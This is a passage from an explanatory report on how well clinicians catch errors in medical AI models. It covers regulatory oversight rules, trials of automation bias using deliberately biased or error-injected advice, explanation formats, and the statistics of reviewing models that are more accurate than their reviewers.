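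This evidence is encouraging but selective. The review accepted only studies from highly ranked journals, and teams whose model lost to the clinicians may have been less likely to publish there. Santos and Amorim-Lopes also found small samples, little testing across countries and ethnic groups, and too little reporting of calibration. For a hospital where doctors will keep making the decisions, the comparisons of clinicians with and without a model's help are more relevant than those of models against clinicians.

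The choice of clinicians to compare a model with can determine the result. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI, most often GPT-4. The models were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than expert physicians but about as accurate as non-expert ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are out of date. But a paper can still make a model look better by comparing it with junior doctors, or with specialists who see only a photograph when they would normally examine the patient.

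### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for machine-learning devices in 2021. The principles include drawing on clinical and other expertise throughout a product's life and testing how well people perform together with the model. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and need not rely mainly on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

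The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and, as Gaber and colleagues point out, systems for emergency triage. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as triage from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers and hospitals need to check which dates now apply.

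Neither the Act nor the FDA's principles specify how many clinicians must take part in a review or how many cases they must check. A developer could involve clinicians at every stage and still have only two of them check 50 predictions.

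## How well clinicians catch a model's errors

Clinician review protects patients from a model's wrong predictions only if the clinician recognises them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in a brief that clinicians don't always do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

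Clinicians may have to catch a model's errors before its release or during its use. Before release, they judge the model by looking at many predictions together, often with the outcomes known, and the developers can correct a fault for every later patient. During use, a doctor judges one prediction for one patient, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Most trials of error detection imitate the second situation.

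### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

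Each clinician assessed two patients without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

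Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. With one, it changed as follows:

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | None | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval leaves that uncertain, because it includes a recovery of almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy, though it excludes a full recovery.

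These figures also give a rough idea of how often a model can fail before doctors would do better without it. If a share f of its predictions is biased in this way and the rest are standard, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

2.9 × (1 − f) − 11.3 × f

which reaches zero at f = 0.20. For patients like these, a model that misleads in more than one case in five is worse than no model.

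### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

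Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with advice that contained errors, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

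Only half the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall effect. If the second group scored 84.9% on its three cases without errors, it must have scored about 62% on the other three to average 73.3%.

The trial in Pakistan can't show how much of that loss is harm, because no group worked without ChatGPT and the trial therefore compares wrong advice with right advice. If these physicians would have scored 62% on the three cases unaided, the errors merely deprived them of help. Wrong advice clearly did harm in the American trial, which had an unaided baseline. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the results show that the course did not eliminate the effect, but not whether it reduced it.

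The result may also have little to do with AI, because a mistaken referral letter might have misled the same physicians just as much. To test whether wrong advice is more misleading when it comes from AI, researchers would have to give some participants the same advice under a colleague's name. If wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, warning them about AI may help less than telling them which advice is likely to be reliable.

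### Experience and trust

Experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than less experienced ones, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

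| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the model's suggestions were correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown which radiologists could cope with its mistakes. Even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell much more than in the American trial, partly because this study compared wrong advice with correct advice. Starting with ten correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less watchful.

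*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, reports a smaller effect in a simulation with trainee radiologists. The trainees chose the right management in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0%) when a language model's risk estimate was right, and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was deliberately wrong. Trainees early in their residency accounted for most of the decline, while advanced trainees were about as accurate either way.

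Clinicians' stated trust in a prediction does not show whether they will follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The same article contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on themselves and followed right advice more than wrong advice. Overreliance is therefore not universal, but specialists who routinely ignore a model get little benefit from it, even though they avoid its errors.

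### What explanations do for error detection

Many developers respond to this problem by adding explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, looked for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of image-based models. They found 51 and excluded 90 other articles at the last stage because no health professional had taken part in the evaluation.

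The effect of an explanation on clinicians seems to depend on its type. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a model, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. In several studies, clinicians' opinions and measured performance both improved when explanations showed similar cases or named recognisable clinical features. This may be because a heatmap shows which region of an image the model used, but not how the model used it. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

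In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases. One group worked without model output, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in.

| Output from GPT-4 | Accuracy of its first diagnosis | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
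|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors find and correct errors.

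The last column gives little support for that conclusion. Radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often with the full reasoning as with almost none. The full reasoning may have helped mainly by convincing radiologists when GPT-4 was right, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. When they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, but this comparison excluded many of the cases in which advice could make a difference. The figure of 30% comes from four cases and includes radiologists who might have made the same mistake alone.

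Doctors repeated GPT-4's errors at the highest rate when it gave a ranked list of diagnoses, a format they find familiar. This is unexpected, because listing alternatives should discourage them from settling on one diagnosis too soon. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in this format, and the higher rate may be partly because some of those wrong answers were more believable than the ones in other formats.

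Experts' improvements to an explanation can also make it less useful for finding errors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses and a separate algorithm that explains them. Before release, three specialists repeatedly reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into mathematical constraints until the specialists agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense.

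Those constraints apply to the explanations and don't change the network that calculates the doses. If that network had learned something like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, a constraint could hide it from the doctors who use the system. Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident when they worked with the system, but only the junior ones chose doses significantly more accurately. The senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed.

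### Checking a judgement against its source

Clinicians corrected a model's errors without adding new ones in a task where they could compare each judgement with the text behind it. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model that judges whether a published randomised trial has particular flaws, such as patients knowing which treatment they received. The model quotes a sentence from the article to support each judgement. Two clinicians chose the passages for the model to read, then separately checked 161 of its judgements about 24 trials. Two experienced reviewers had already agreed on the correct answers.

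| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements by the model | 42 | 43 |
| Corrected | 13 (31%) | 18 (42%) |
| Still wrong after checking | 29 | 25 |
| Right judgements changed to wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

Checking raised accuracy from about 74% to 82% for one clinician and from 73% to 84% for the other, and neither clinician changed a correct answer to a wrong one. However, more than half of the errors remained, even though the clinicians were explicitly told to check everything and had the evidence on the screen.

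Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion, since the two experienced reviewers at first disagreed on 12 of the 161 judgements. Even if all 12 were among the errors the first clinician missed, that clinician would still have missed 17 clear errors. Li and colleagues did not report how the clinicians would have done without the model, so it is unclear whether its answers made their judgements worse.

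*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine the harder its output is to verify. A diagnosis is usually harder to verify than a quotation. A surgeon can compare a CRP value with the laboratory report in seconds, but can't look up whether a patient's risk of a leak is really 40%.

### Missed errors in a review before release

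The same weakness distorts a pre-release review if the clinicians see the model's answers first. If Li and colleagues had had no agreed answers and had estimated the model's error rate by counting corrections, they would have reported 8% or 11%, depending on the clinician, when the true rate was about 26%. The error rates in the emergency triage study by Gaber and colleagues may be too low for the same reason.

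A small review is also much less reassuring when the reviewer misses errors. If a surgeon who notices only 31% of errors finds none in 50 predictions, the upper limit on the true error rate is 19%, compared with 5.8% for a surgeon who notices every error.

A team can estimate what share of a model's errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors. It might mix 20 predictions known to be wrong into a set of 200 ordinary ones. If the reviewers catch 8 of the 20, they detect about 40% of errors. If they also rightly reject 6% of the ordinary predictions, the model's true error rate is about 6/0.4 = 15%. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 32%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own, because reviewers will catch absurd ones more easily.

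However, clinicians reviewing a model before release can examine its predictions for a whole group of patients together. Suppose a team applies the age-biased pneumonia model to 200 past patients, 60 of whom were 80 or older. The model predicts pneumonia for all 60, but only 20 of them had it. A clinician who sees those numbers will suspect the model, but might accept any one of the 60 predictions alone. The American trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on doctors to notice such a bias in use, and against reviews that show clinicians a few heatmaps. It provides little evidence about reviews that compare a model's predictions for groups of patients with their known outcomes.

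### When the model is more accurate than its reviewer

On some diagnostic tasks, models are now far more accurate than the doctors who might review them, although clinicians have so far been presumed to be the authority. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of experts, who update their hypotheses as results arrive.

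On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the physicians scored 22% on the hard cases without reference materials, and that they worked alone and the comparison included no specialist teams. The gap was narrower in another study of emergency patients, reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

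Suppose a physician disagrees with such a model. To see how strongly this suggests that the model is wrong, assume that the two make their errors independently and never give the same wrong diagnosis. Whenever the model is wrong, they will then disagree. When the model is right, they will disagree only if the physician is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − d, where d is the physician's accuracy. By Bayes' rule,

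odds of a model error after disagreement = odds before × 1 / (1 − d)

With d = 0.36, disagreement multiplies the odds of an error by only 1.6. With d = 0.90 it would multiply them by 10. The last row of the table shows a model that is weaker than its reviewer:

| Accuracy of model and clinician | Chance that the model is wrong | The same chance once the clinician disagrees | Chance that the clinician is right in a disagreement |
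|---|---|---|---|
| 83% and 36% (very hard cases) | 17% | 24% | 9% |
| 80% and 47% (typical emergency cases) | 20% | 32% | 15% |
| 67% and 55% (OpenAI model) | 33% | 52% | 29% |
| 70% and 90% (invented) | 30% | 81% | 73% |

On the very hard cases, a physician who overruled the model at every disagreement would be right in about one of every eleven disagreements. Real errors are not independent, because a case that one diagnostician gets wrong is often hard for the other, so the physician is even less likely to be right when the model is wrong. A specialist in the relevant disease may be much more accurate than a general physician, in which case the specialist's disagreement should count for more.

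The number of objections clinicians raise is therefore no longer a good measure of a model's errors. If physicians with an accuracy of 36% wrote down their own diagnoses first, they would disagree with MAI-DxO in about 70% of the hard cases, although it is wrong in 17%. Showing them its diagnosis and reasoning might help them recognise a right answer they would not have found, but it also exposes them to automation bias. A team needs a reference that depends on neither the clinicians nor the model, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course.

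In use, a better model also leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes of the opposite kind. If the model's accuracy is m, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its right answers, accuracy after review is

m × (1 − s) + (1 − m) × c

Review raises accuracy only if s, the share of the model's right answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones, is smaller than c × (1 − m) / m, where c is the share of the model's wrong answers that the clinician corrects and m is the model's accuracy. For the first clinician in the study by Li and colleagues, c was 0.31, so s must be below 6.3% when the model is right 83% of the time and below 1.6% when it is right 95% of the time. That clinician changed none of 119 right answers to wrong ones, but the true rate could still be about 2.5%, which would make review lower the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time.

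Clinicians who diagnose less accurately than a model can still find some of its faults. They may know that a blood sample came from another patient, or that a hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care. Others can check such facts, so the weight of an objection based on them doesn't depend on the clinician's diagnostic record. If the clinician simply favours a different diagnosis, ordering another test will often be more sensible than choosing between the two.

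Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Because the physicians work independently, the model's answers will not influence them. When the two disagree, the researchers will need the patient's eventual diagnosis to determine whether the model, the physicians or both were wrong.
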